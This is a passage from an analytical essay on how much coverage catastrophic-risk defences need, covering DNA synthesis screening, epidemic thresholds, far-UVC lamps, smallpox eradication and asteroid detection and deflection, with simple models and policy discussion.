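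The assumption that k = 3 fits Bostrom's own illustration fairly well. He supposes that a new technology might let an average person kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with roughly equal probability. Killing 15 per cent of eight billion people, or 1.2 billion, would then take anywhere from 1,200 attackers down to one.

The result also depends on where N starts. If N were 30 and k were 3, the risk would start at 49 per cent, and halving N would still cut it by 10 percentage points, or about a fifth. If all 8,000 people in the residual had the means to attack and no technology required more than 1,200 of them, halving their number would not reduce the risk.

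The assumed distribution of M matters even more. If M were equally likely to be any whole number from one to a million, halving N would halve the risk. But that would also mean a 90 per cent chance that devastation requires more than 100,000 attackers, which is a strange thing to believe about an unknown technology. Bostrom's assumption is more sensible, though it reflects ignorance rather than data.

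The least realistic assumption is that everyone who is willing and able to attack will succeed. Suppose instead that the task is so difficult that each of the 8,000 has only a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding in a given year, though one success is enough to devastate civilisation. The total risk is then 0.8 per cent a year, and halving the number of attackers reduces it to 0.4 per cent. The risk falls almost in proportion, as it did for the twenty laboratories in the previous section. Bostrom's figure therefore applies to weapons that are easy to use and reliable. For difficult ones, a programme that reaches only half of the potential attackers could be well worth funding.

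### Guarded gates

In the cases so far, people were left uncovered by chance. Some measures need nearly complete coverage for a separate reason, displacement, which happens when people who are turned away try elsewhere.

Imagine a walled city with a great many gates. A share c of them have guards, who turn away every dangerous person and never make a mistake. Someone who tries n gates at random fails only if all of them have guards, and the probability of that is cⁿ. The chance of getting in is therefore

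1 − cⁿ

The table gives this chance for one try and for five. It also shows how the chance changes if half of all refusals end in an arrest, and if the person knows where an unguarded gate is. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Gates with guards (per cent) | One try | Five tries | Five tries, with arrests | Knows the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 97 | 67 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | 67 | 33 | 100 |
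| 95 | 5 | 23 | 9 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 100 |

If someone tries a gate at random five times, guarding the first half of the gates lowers their chance of getting through only from 100 to 97 per cent. Guarding the last fifth lowers it from 67 per cent to zero. If they know which gates are unguarded, guards don't help at all until every gate has one.

The city can also become safer without extra guards. With 80 per cent coverage, arresting half of those who are turned away roughly halves the chance that someone succeeds within five tries. Keeping the gap secret also helps, because people who don't know about it belong in one of the table's other columns.

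### How many DNA suppliers screen their orders?

Screening synthetic DNA orders resembles the guarded gates more closely than most real measures do, and specialists disagree about how complete it has to be. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, write that "systemic risk remains anchored to the least stringent nodes". IFP argues that this weakest-link view is mistaken because it accounts only for suppliers refusing dangerous orders. Screening can also deter people from ordering and alert the police to those who do.

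Zakaria and colleagues worry about an attacker who knows which suppliers would fill the order, while IFP relies on attackers not knowing this and on some of them being arrested. In IFP's model, which produced the curve described earlier, an attacker may give up before ordering, be refused, come under investigation or try again. The target of 80 per cent of firms makes little sense without these extra steps, since someone who tried five suppliers at random would otherwise succeed two times in three. IFP also says that nothing special happens at exactly 80 per cent, and that 75 per cent would be much better than 30.

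This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it isn't yet strong. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA ordered by mail, and the model itself is available only on request and was written by employees of the funder Sentinel Bio. The argument also holds only if attackers remain unsure which firms screen, so IFP warns against publishing lists of firms that do, even though being listed would help a firm's business. IFP prefers national mandates, because an attacker must then assume that any firm in the country may be screening.

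Estimates of current screening coverage differ widely. Zakaria and colleagues used a worldwide map of DNA suppliers compiled by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Swiss organisation. Only 69 of more than 700 known providers, less than 10 per cent, had screening that the public could identify. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, estimated in 2017 that its members had 80 per cent of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*.

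Both figures could be correct. The consortium includes some of the largest firms, so a small share of providers may account for most of the DNA. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) explains that the map's 700 companies include resellers and distributors, whereas IFP's figure of roughly 200 counts only firms that provide gene-length DNA. Some firms may also screen without saying so publicly. The true share of firms that screen is therefore probably above 10 per cent, but nobody seems to know by how much. The 80 per cent figure is nine years old and comes from the industry.

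A similar difficulty affects forecasts of what new laws could do. Hopkins estimates that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. Including its effect on foreign suppliers, an American law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. But a determined attacker would choose among firms, and far fewer than half of the firms might fill half of all orders.

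Honest customers may also move to firms that do little or no screening, since those firms may offer lower prices and faster delivery. Firms that screen pay for a benefit that goes mostly to other people. There is no known case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, as IFP acknowledges, so a supplier may see little reason to bear the cost. Voluntary coverage could therefore stall well below the level at which screening starts to work. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* adds that buyers and governments have no agreed way to check a firm's claim that it screens.

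### Screening laws

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* points out that no binding global rule requires every supplier to screen. An international technical standard, ISO 20688-2, has covered screening since 2024, but countries and firms are free to ignore it.

Earlier American policies allowed suppliers to vouch for themselves. Under the policy of November 2026, a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, will test the screening systems. NTI reports that a grant holder that violates the policy could lose its funding and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and a future administration could change it without asking Congress.

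A Senate bill, S. 3741, would also cover buyers without federal research money. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced it on 29 January 2026. It would require screening by every firm that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and tests that imitate an attack (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee (PolicySoup's *S. 3741 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). A House bill with a similar purpose, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Policy Lenses*). Neither had become law by mid-November. Both will lapse if they haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. NTI wants them to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the new Congress.

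Compulsory screening has unusually wide support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of it, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). The manufacturers also have a commercial interest, since a law would impose the cost of screening on competitors that do not yet screen. Hopkins warns that large firms could use such rules to entrench themselves.

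Elsewhere, most rules are still proposals or voluntary. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require all firms making or selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5 per cent of global annual revenue. Hopkins expects the EU to adopt it in 2027. A New Zealand bill that would make screening compulsory has stalled because of a dispute over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since 2024. China and India have no national screening policy, although major Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium and say they screen.

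Zakaria and colleagues advise governments not to demand the most advanced screening from every firm at once. Many providers outside the leading countries do not oppose screening but lack money, expertise or clear national rules, and a standard they cannot meet might lead them to give up on screening. If protection depends heavily on the firms that do least, getting every firm to do basic checks is better than perfecting the checks at firms that already screen.

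Some of the strongest supporters of screening do not see it as a permanent solution. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* (S. 3741) calls screening a "stopgap" while the government develops a more comprehensive system. Monrad and colleagues, who helped to set the 80 per cent target, accept that technical progress may make screening less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give it lower priority.

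### Tyranny and partial protection

Universal surveillance could itself lead to an existential catastrophe. A system that let a government stop nearly every illegal act would also help a tyrant stop nearly every act of resistance, and permanent totalitarian rule is on Greaves's list of existential catastrophes. Bostrom says almost nothing about these downsides because, he explains, they are already well known. He adds that he does not consider them weak and that any overall judgement would have to take them into account. His imaginary system includes close monitoring of the officers who run it, but it is hard to see who could enforce this against such a powerful government.

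The objection is especially serious for a partly built system, because much of the danger would come before much of the protection. On Bostrom's assumptions, stopping 90 per cent of potential attackers would remove only 17 to 33 per cent of the risk, but a government that could watch 90 per cent of its population would already have most of what it needed to oppress them.

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to stop. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after persecution in China's Cultural Revolution. The novel is weak evidence for the size of the effect. But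 if surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers, it would have to stop more than half of them to make the world safer. A system that stopped 99 per cent would easily do so, but a patchy and oppressive one might not.

Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's policies. The first is to resist totalitarian movements. Doing so would shrink the residual or at least stop it from growing. If Bostrom is right about halving the residual, this would do little against the easiest weapons, though there are many other reasons to do it. The second is to map the technologies that could exist, so that people can find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares the map to a good mechanic's mental picture of a car, which is useful without showing every part. A single research team might be able to draw such a map, but everyone capable of developing a black ball would have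 to leave it alone, and telling them why could spread the dangerous idea. In Bostrom's imaginary history, the physicist Leo Szilard faces the same dilemma.

Another objection is that the argument for universal coverage focuses too much on determined experts. Partial coverage can still prevent many accidents, as in the case of the twenty laboratories. And many people with bad intentions are impatient or incompetent, and may give up after one refusal.

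In the gate example, suppose that 100 dangerous people want to enter the city. Ninety will try one gate at random and then go home, and ten know where the gap is. With guards on 80 per cent of the gates, 72 of the 100 fail to get in. But if each of the ten well-informed people has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe once inside, and each of the others has a one-in-100,000 chance, the total risk falls by only 7 per cent.

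But if the ninety were more capable, each with a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the same guards would reduce the risk by about 65 per cent. The value of partial coverage therefore depends largely on how much harm unskilled people could do. IFP describes a trial, partly funded by Sentinel Bio, in which 153 novices did laboratory work for eight weeks, some with access to AI language models from mid-2025. The models did not substantially help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the novices who had them did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. IFP expects later models to help more. If IFP is right, screening most suppliers will prevent a larger share of the risk than it does now, although the total risk will also be higher.

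## Which measures work only above a certain level of coverage?

Epidemics are the clearest case of a threshold. An outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the average is below one. A measure that lowers the average from 2.5 to 1.2 slows the outbreak, while one that lowers it to 0.9 ends the outbreak.

### The epidemic threshold

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune and nobody takes precautions. Let R be the same average once a measure is in place. Suppose that the measure covers a share c of all transmission and blocks a share e of what it covers. If half of all infections happen in rooms with lamps, for example, and the lamps prevent 80 per cent of those, then c is 0.5, e is 0.8 and the lamps block 40 per cent of all transmission. In general,

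R = R₀(1 − ce)

The outbreak dies out if R is less than 1, which requires that

ce > 1 − 1/R₀

For an influenza-like virus with an R₀ of 1.35, a measure must block 26 per cent of transmission. If e is 0.8, this takes about 32 per cent coverage. For a virus with an R₀ of 2.5, similar to the early strains of SARS-CoV-2, the measure must block 60 per cent of transmission, which takes 75 per cent coverage at the same e. Measles has an R₀ of perhaps 15, so a measure would have to block 93 per cent of transmission in a population without immunity. A measure with an e of 0.8 could not do this even at full coverage.

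Coverage below the threshold still does some good. If people mix at random and stay immune after recovering, the share z of the population that an epidemic eventually infects is given by

z = 1 − exp(−Rz)

where exp(−Rz) is the chance that a person escapes infection throughout the epidemic. The table shows this share for a measure with an e of 0.8. It is a stylised calculation, not a forecast.

| Share of transmission covered (per cent) | People infected if R₀ = 1.35 (per cent) | People infected if R₀ = 2.5 (per cent) |
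|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 89 |
| 10 | 36 | 86 |
| 20 | 23 | 82 |
| 30 | 5 | 77 |
| 40 | 0 | 69 |
| 50 | 0 | 58 |
| 60 | 0 | 42 |
| 70 | 0 | 18 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

With an R₀ of 2.5, raising coverage from zero to 10 per cent spares 3 per cent of the population, while raising it from 60 to 70 per cent spares about 25 per cent. A funder who paid for the first 10 per cent would achieve little unless others paid for the rest.

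Partial coverage also slows an outbreak. When R is 2.5, an outbreak needs about 15 rounds of infection to grow a millionfold. At 50 per cent coverage R falls to 1.5, and the same growth takes 34 rounds. If each round lasts five days, the delay is about three months, which could be enough time to begin making a vaccine.

### Far-UVC lamps in a simulated population

MRC-IDE, a group of disease modellers at Imperial College London, used a simulation called Helios to estimate how far-UVC lamps could affect the spread of disease. Helios tracks individuals as they infect one another in homes, schools, workplaces and places of leisure. The modellers put lamps in 0 to 80 per cent of the floor area outside homes, in steps of ten percentage points, and assumed that the lamps blocked 40, 60 or 80 per cent of transmission where they were installed. They ran each combination 25 times.

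They also compared placing the lamps at random with placing them in the riskiest places first. Risk varied with ventilation, and a workplace near the top of the range was about six times as risky as one near the bottom. The table shows how much the lamps reduced a new epidemic at 10 per cent coverage, assuming they blocked 80 per cent of transmission nearby.

| Reduction (per cent) | Influenza-like, random | Influenza-like, riskiest first | SARS-CoV-2-like, random | SARS-CoV-2-like, riskiest first |
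|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total number infected | 7.1 | 12.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| Number infectious at the peak | 14.0 | 29.3 | 6.8 | 11.1 |

MRC-IDE's summary gives the reductions in total infections as about 7 and 1 per cent. The first figure assumes that lamps block 80 per cent of transmission and the second assumes 60 per cent, which exaggerates the contrast. If lamps block 60 per cent in both cases, the reductions are 5.5 and 1.2 per cent.

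The lamps do less against the SARS-CoV-2-like virus because it spreads more easily. Someone who avoids catching it at work will probably catch it elsewhere, and without lamps the simulated epidemic reaches 90 per cent of the population. The influenza-like virus is much closer to the threshold, so a small cut in transmission prevents a larger share of infections. In both cases the peak falls more than the total because slower spread delays some infections. The delays are short, though. With lamps that block 60 per cent of transmission, random placement delays the influenza peak by 6 days and the SARS-CoV-2 peak by 2 days. Putting lamps in the riskiest places first increases these delays to 16 and 6 days.

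These effects are smaller than those in the stylised table, mainly because coverage here is a share of floor area outside homes, not of all transmission. Ten per cent of that floor area accounts for less than 10 per cent of transmission, since much transmission happens at home. The influenza-like virus may also spread faster than an R₀ of about 1.35 implies. MRC-IDE mostly gives that figure but in one place gives 1.5, which fits the simulation better: without lamps, the epidemic infects 61 per cent of people. An R₀ of 1.5 would raise the threshold from 32 to 42 per cent of transmission.

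In the simulation, lamps that blocked 80 per cent of transmission prevented the influenza epidemic entirely in some runs with 60 per cent coverage, if they were installed in the riskiest places first. No combination prevented the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic, although the best ones cut its peak by about 60 per cent. Transmission at home helps to explain why. If a third of transmission happened at home, lamps in all buildings except homes would cover only 67 per cent of it, below the 75 per cent threshold given by the formula.

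Choosing where to place lamps helped most when there were few of them. As coverage rises, the two strategies cover more of the same rooms, and at 100 per cent they are identical. Knowing which rooms are badly ventilated is therefore most valuable early on.

### How much could cleaner air reduce transmission?

Lamps are one of several ways to clean indoor air. Buildings can also bring in more outdoor air, filter indoor air, or use conventional ultraviolet light at 254 nanometres. This light harms skin and eyes, so installers aim it above people's heads.

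In May 2023, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities, two non-profit organisations, estimated that mass deployment of such measures would cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68 per cent. If R₀ were 15, this would leave R at 4.8, and nearly everyone would still be infected. They have since withdrawn that version of their report, describing it as misleading or mathematically underspecified in several places. In the revised report, they estimate that ideal adoption in all public buildings in the United States would cut transmission of respiratory illnesses by 30 to 75 per cent, with a median of 52.5 per cent.

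For a virus with an R₀ of 2.5, the low estimate, a 30 per cent cut in transmission, would leave R at 1.75, and about 71 per cent of people would be infected. The median estimate would leave R at 1.19, and about 30 per cent would be infected. The high estimate, a 75 per cent cut, would bring R below 1 and prevent an epidemic. The difference between the low and high estimates therefore matters far more than it would for a measure without a threshold.

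Upgrading every public building in the United States would cost an estimated $120 billion to $420 billion. A 1 per cent reduction in the risk of another pandemic as bad as COVID-19 is estimated to be worth $100 billion. On these figures, the programme would pay for itself if it reduced that risk by 1.2 to 4.2 per cent, even without counting its effect on ordinary colds and influenza. But the study behind these estimates had no model linking transmission in a single room to transmission across a whole population, and reviewers asked for this limitation to be made clearer.

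### Do people actually get fewer infections?

Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* describes a 2022 laboratory experiment in which far-UVC reduced airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98.4 per cent. That was equivalent to replacing all the air 184 times an hour, whereas US health authorities recommend at least five air changes an hour in workplaces. But it is not yet known how much reducing airborne pathogens reduces disease, according to Founders Pledge's *Germicidal Ultraviolet Light and Disease Transmission Reduction*.

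Field trials of air cleaning have given much weaker results. Researchers in South Australia put conventional ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of four care homes and switched them on and off in six-week cycles. ASCP's *Germicidal UV Lights In Common Areas Of Long-Term Elder Care Facilities* (2025) reports 3.81 respiratory infections per zone in each cycle with the lamps on and 4.17 with them off, which the researchers judged to be similar. A secondary analysis that pooled all the cycles did find a benefit. In InSight+ (2026), the researchers put it at 12.2 per cent fewer infections, or more than 90 fewer a year for every 1,000 residents.

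A 12 per cent cut in transmission would be useful in a care home, but it would not be enough to prevent most epidemics. If lamps everywhere achieved that cut, an R₀ of 2.5 would fall to 2.2, still well above the threshold of 1 at which an epidemic can spread. The trial may understate what wider installation could do, because residents also meet carers and each other in bedrooms, where there were no lamps.

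Air filters have done no better. A British trial compared 48 care homes given portable purifiers with 47 homes without them, and found no evidence of fewer winter respiratory infections (CIDRAP's *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?*). Mass General Brigham's *Study Finds HEPA Purifiers Alone May Not Be Enough* reports that, in a study of 200 American classrooms, pupils' exposure to airborne viruses was still high in rooms with purifiers.

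The most encouraging evidence comes from the 1940s, when William Wells and his colleagues fitted upper-room ultraviolet lamps in schools near Philadelphia and the spread of measles fell drastically (Scientific American's *These UV Devices Could Keep Indoor Air Free of Viruses*). Later trials in other schools were disappointing. A common explanation is that the children also met outside the treated rooms, for example on school buses. If so, the lamps may have worked in those rooms, but too much transmission happened elsewhere.

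None of these trials tested far-UVC, for which there is less evidence. *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (2026) reviews 14 studies, of which 12 were experiments lasting minutes or hours and only two followed rooms in normal use. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, by Nix, Meeker and colleagues, sets out the plan for a randomised trial in care homes in Nova Scotia. The trial enrolled 550 people and finished in May 2025, but its results do not appear to be public yet.

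Without good field data, economic estimates depend heavily on models. *Cost–benefit analysis of far-UVC lamps for reducing indoor infection transmission* (Matysik, Christian and colleagues, 2026) modelled restaurants, offices and waiting rooms in Switzerland and Germany, using software from the physics laboratory CERN that estimates the risk of airborne infection in a room. The table gives the value of the modelled benefits per unit of cost.

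| Scenario | Switzerland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Normal winter (22 weeks) | 30–290 | 10–110 |
| COVID-like pandemic (one 4-week wave) | 65–430 | 30–190 |
| Severe pandemic (one 8-week wave) | 2,300–20,500 | 1,000–9,000 |

These ratios are very high, and Matysik and colleagues call for real-world validation. A room-level model can also overstate the benefit, since someone who avoids infection in a restaurant may catch the same virus at home. But even if the true benefits were a tenth of those in the model, lamps would at least break even in a normal winter. This matters for a measure with a threshold, because the first buildings to install lamps would gain something even if too few others followed to stop a pandemic.

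### How far has deployment got?

Nobody seems to have counted the buildings with far-UVC lamps, but coverage is certainly tiny. BlueDot's *The Far-UVC Awareness Gap* describes interviews with some early users. Most were enthusiastic, and one, a charity for homeless people, reported a COVID-19 transmission rate of 4 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in the surrounding city. This comparison is weak evidence, because the charity may have differed from the city in many other ways. A military base had switched off most of its lamps over worries about cancer.

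Price is becoming less of an obstacle, as a basic lamp now sells for about $500. The lack of trials is harder to fix. Works in Progress explains that no manufacturer will pay for an expensive trial if its competitors can benefit from the result for free. Regulators also don't have to approve the lamps, so no official body reassures the public that they are safe and effective. The evidence is a public good of the best-shot kind described earlier, because one well-run trial could inform every building owner in the world.

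Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, is trying to fill the gap and has funded several teams to build the evidence for far-UVC. The first results were expected in mid-2026, according to UNMC's *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient* (2025). A trial that measures infections will take longer. In January 2026, Blueprint was still inviting researchers to propose how to run one (Nnadi, 2026, *Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*).

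The US government is spending $150 million on new technology for cleaner air (SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026)). In October 2026 CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against hospital infections, announced pilots of upper-room ultraviolet devices throughout hospitals, starting with letters of intent in Manitoba and British Columbia. Treating a whole building is a better test of a threshold measure than treating a few common rooms, although patients and staff will still catch infections outside.

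Founders Pledge warns against moving too fast. A safety scare could turn the public against every kind of germicidal light for many years, perhaps including years when a pandemic is more likely than it is now. A small gain in speed would not be worth that risk.

### How health workers eradicated smallpox

Putting lamps in the riskiest rooms made them somewhat more effective in the Helios simulation. In the campaign against smallpox, choosing whom to vaccinate made a much larger difference.

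The World Health Assembly resolved to eradicate smallpox in 1959, but made limited progress until it intensified the programme in 1967. The initial plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of each country's population, which was close to the theoretical threshold. *Herd immunity* reports that the epidemiologists Roy Anderson and Robert May later put this threshold at 70 to 80 per cent, which implies an R₀ of about 3.3 to 5 if the vaccine is perfect.

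Mass vaccination against smallpox worked in some countries, particularly richer ones with reliable vaccines, but often failed elsewhere, even where coverage was well above the threshold. In Central Java, a 1969 survey found that more than 95 per cent of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the region had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among the unvaccinated (*Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*). India reached the 80 per cent goal in 1973 and still recorded 88,114 cases.

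The formula for the threshold assumes that people mix at random, but the people vaccinators missed often lived close together. Suppose R₀ is 4. If 95 per cent of people are immune and the rest are spread evenly, R is 0.2 and smallpox disappears. If the rest live in communities where only half of the people they meet are immune, R is 2 in those communities and the disease keeps spreading. Vaccinators made this worse by revaccinating people who were easy to reach, such as schoolchildren, so the number of vaccinations rose while the same people stayed unvaccinated. The WHO's experts responded by asking for 100 per cent coverage, which many people considered impossible.

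The alternative to mass vaccination against smallpox was surveillance and containment, in which health workers looked for cases, isolated the patients, and vaccinated their contacts and neighbours. *The Role of Research in Viral Disease Eradication and Elimination Programs* describes early plans that already included weekly reports of cases and vaccination around them, but mass vaccination came first in practice. That began to change in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, when the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for everyone and used it around known outbreaks. Transmission there stopped within about six months, although roughly half the population had not been vaccinated.

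In India, teams searched for smallpox cases from house to house, and the country had its last case in May 1975, less than two years after the searches began. The world's last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977.

If health workers had vaccinated 200 people around each of India's 88,114 recorded cases in 1973, they would have needed about 18 million doses, enough for 3 per cent of the population. Many cases went unrecorded, but even several times as many doses would have been far fewer than mass vaccination required.

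Containment still needed very high coverage, but of surveillance rather than vaccination. Searchers had to find nearly every outbreak, since one they missed could restart the epidemic. Looking for a rash is much easier than vaccinating everyone, and searchers could do it repeatedly. Earlier mass vaccination also helped by slowing the spread, which gave them more time to reach each outbreak.

### Would the same strategy work against other diseases?

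Finding cases works best when people don't infect others until they have symptoms. The threshold formula can show why. Let p be the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, and suppose that health workers isolate a share q of patients as soon as symptoms appear. Then

R = R₀(1 − q(1 − p))

This is the earlier formula with new meanings for c and e. Coverage is now the share of cases that health workers find, and the measure blocks only transmission after symptoms begin. If health workers find every case as soon as symptoms begin, R equals R₀p, so isolation alone can stop an outbreak only if p is less than 1/R₀. That threshold is 25 per cent for an R₀ of 4 and 40 per cent for an R₀ of 2.5.

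Most smallpox transmission came after the rash appeared, so isolating patients could prevent much of it. In a model of a deliberate release in Great Britain, isolating 90 per cent of patients at the end of the early fever brought R down to about 1 without any vaccination (*Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain*). Tracing and vaccinating contacts then only had to reduce R slightly further. People with SARS were not contagious before they had recognisable symptoms, and *Avian Influenza* gives this as the main reason health authorities quickly contained the 2003 outbreak, which spread to several continents. By contrast, people with influenza can infect others before they feel ill.

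COVID-19 was also much harder to contain. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* describes a model in which tracing and isolation succeeded for R₀ above 2.5 when less than 1 per cent of transmission came before symptoms. This limit is far stricter than the 40 per cent above, probably because real health services find some cases late and miss others. Models suggested that checks on travellers would also miss many cases, detecting only 34 to 54 per cent of infected passengers.

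Smallpox also spread slowly, with about two weeks between one person's infection and the next. If R₀ is 4, a single case leads to 16 new cases in the second round of infection, about four weeks later. With only three days between rounds, the same R₀ would produce about 260,000 new cases in the ninth round, within the same four weeks. No team could trace the contacts of so many people. Contact tracing failed in this way against foot-and-mouth disease in British livestock, although it had worked against smallpox and SARS (*The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics*).

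Health workers had other advantages against smallpox. The rash was easy to recognise, survivors stayed immune for life, and no animals carried the virus. A good vaccine had existed for well over a century, and it could protect people even when given a few days after exposure. By the end of the 1960s the vaccine came as a freeze-dried powder that survived tropical heat, and vaccinators used a forked needle that almost anyone could learn to use in minutes. More than 95 per cent of vaccinations succeeded (*Smallpox Eradication*).

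A new pathogen, natural or engineered, would at first have no vaccine. If it also spread quickly and before symptoms appeared, health workers would lose most of what made containment possible. The worst case is what Founders Pledge calls a "stealthy" pandemic, one that spreads widely before anyone notices. Cleaner air would still help, since lamps and filters work whether or not anyone knows a pathogen is there. But they would have to be installed beforehand, without known cases to show where they were needed, so there may be no substitute for wide coverage.

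Measures can reach the threshold together even if none would alone. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* argues that deploying protective equipment, air filters, ultraviolet light and other simple, cheap measures everywhere would remove most existential biological risk. If a new pathogen had an R₀ of 4, cleaner air that cut transmission by 52.5 per cent would lower R to 1.9, and masks that halved the remaining transmission would lower it to 0.95, which would stop the outbreak. This assumes that masks halve transmission everywhere, including at home. If a third of transmission happened at home and people used neither measure there, R could not fall below 1.33, however well both worked elsewhere.

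## When can a small project protect everyone?

Health workers had to fight smallpox in every country that still had it, and germicidal lamps must go into a large share of buildings before they can stop an epidemic. Other measures can protect everyone when deployed on a much smaller scale. A small project may be enough if its benefit doesn't depend on anyone else taking part, as with asteroid defence. It may also be enough if humanity needs only a few survivors, which is the idea behind refuges, or if very few people can yet cause the catastrophe, as with mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms.

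### Finding and deflecting asteroids

An article in Resources, an environmental economics magazine, describes a hypothetical massive asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. A single best effort would be enough to change its orbit. The article argues that one country would pay for this alone if it had to, because its own people would otherwise die along with everyone else.

The argument is convincing for a huge asteroid that astronomers have already found, but weaker for searching for asteroids, especially smaller ones. An object 140 metres across could devastate a region but not the world, and the United States covers only about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface. Most of the benefit of an American search for such objects therefore goes to other countries.

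The search for these objects is far behind schedule. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020. At a later Congressional hearing, covered by the website Inside Outer Space, the subcommittee's chairman cited a NASA estimate that about 44 per cent had been found. If there are 25,000 such objects, a common estimate, roughly 14,000 have yet to be found.

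Astronomers have done much better with the large asteroids that matter most for existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers had found around 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none was on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Only the undiscovered 5 per cent could still do so, which lowers the chance for the coming century to about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids over 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, Ord puts the chance for the coming century below 1 in 150 million.

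NASA spent only about $4 million a year on the search in the 2000s. The search showed that there was much less to worry about, though strictly speaking it did not make the Earth safer, since it did not change the asteroids' orbits. If one of them had been on a collision course, the telescopes would have given decades of warning. They offer less protection against comets from the outer solar system, which may appear only a year or two before they reach Earth.

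The next step is NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope. NASA's *NEO Surveyor* explains that dark asteroids reflect little visible light but glow in the infrared as the Sun warms them. The telescope will also find asteroids that approach from the Sun's direction, which glare hides from ground observatories. Space Odyssey Hub's *NEO Surveyor* puts its budget at $1.2 billion. According to The Washington Times (2026), a report by NASA's Inspector General found that a shortage of funds had pushed the expected launch from 2026 to 2028. The project has since made up some time, and NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date.

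NEO Surveyor could save a city or a whole region, but it can't reduce existential risk by much. Even if it led to the deflection of every remaining asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across, it would prevent a disaster that, on Ord's figures, has a less than 1 in 100,000 chance of happening this century. Many of those impacts would not end civilisation.

### What DART achieved

NASA's DART spacecraft weighed about 580 kilograms and hit the asteroid Dimorphos at roughly 6 kilometres a second. Dimorphos is about 150 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect by timing its orbit. The collision shortened the orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success. Rock thrown backwards by the impact gave Dimorphos an extra push, making the total effect more than three times that of the spacecraft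 alone. The mission cost around $325 million.

Even so, the speed of Dimorphos changed by only about 2.7 millimetres a second. A change this small can still be enough if it comes early. A push along an asteroid's direction of travel alters the time it takes to go round the Sun, so it arrives a little earlier or later on each orbit. The distance d by which it is displaced is roughly

d = 3 × Δv × t

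where Δv is the change in speed and t is the time between the push and the expected impact. With a Δv of 2.7 millimetres a second, it would take about 25 years to displace an asteroid by the radius of the Earth, which is about what is needed to turn a direct hit into a near miss.

An asteroid a kilometre across would be some 300 times as heavy as Dimorphos, so the same collision would change its speed by a 300th as much, and the displacement would take about 7,500 years. An agency would need many spacecraft, much heavier ones or a nuclear explosion to deflect it in time. DART therefore tested a defence against asteroids that could destroy a region, not those that could threaten humanity.

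NASA officials also told a scientific meeting that no deflection mission like DART is ready to launch, according to Particle.news' *NASA Warns 15,000 Medium Near-Earth Asteroids Remain Untracked*. This matters a great deal if the warning is short, but hardly at all if astronomers find a dangerous asteroid decades before impact, because there will be time to build a spacecraft.

### Refuges and islands

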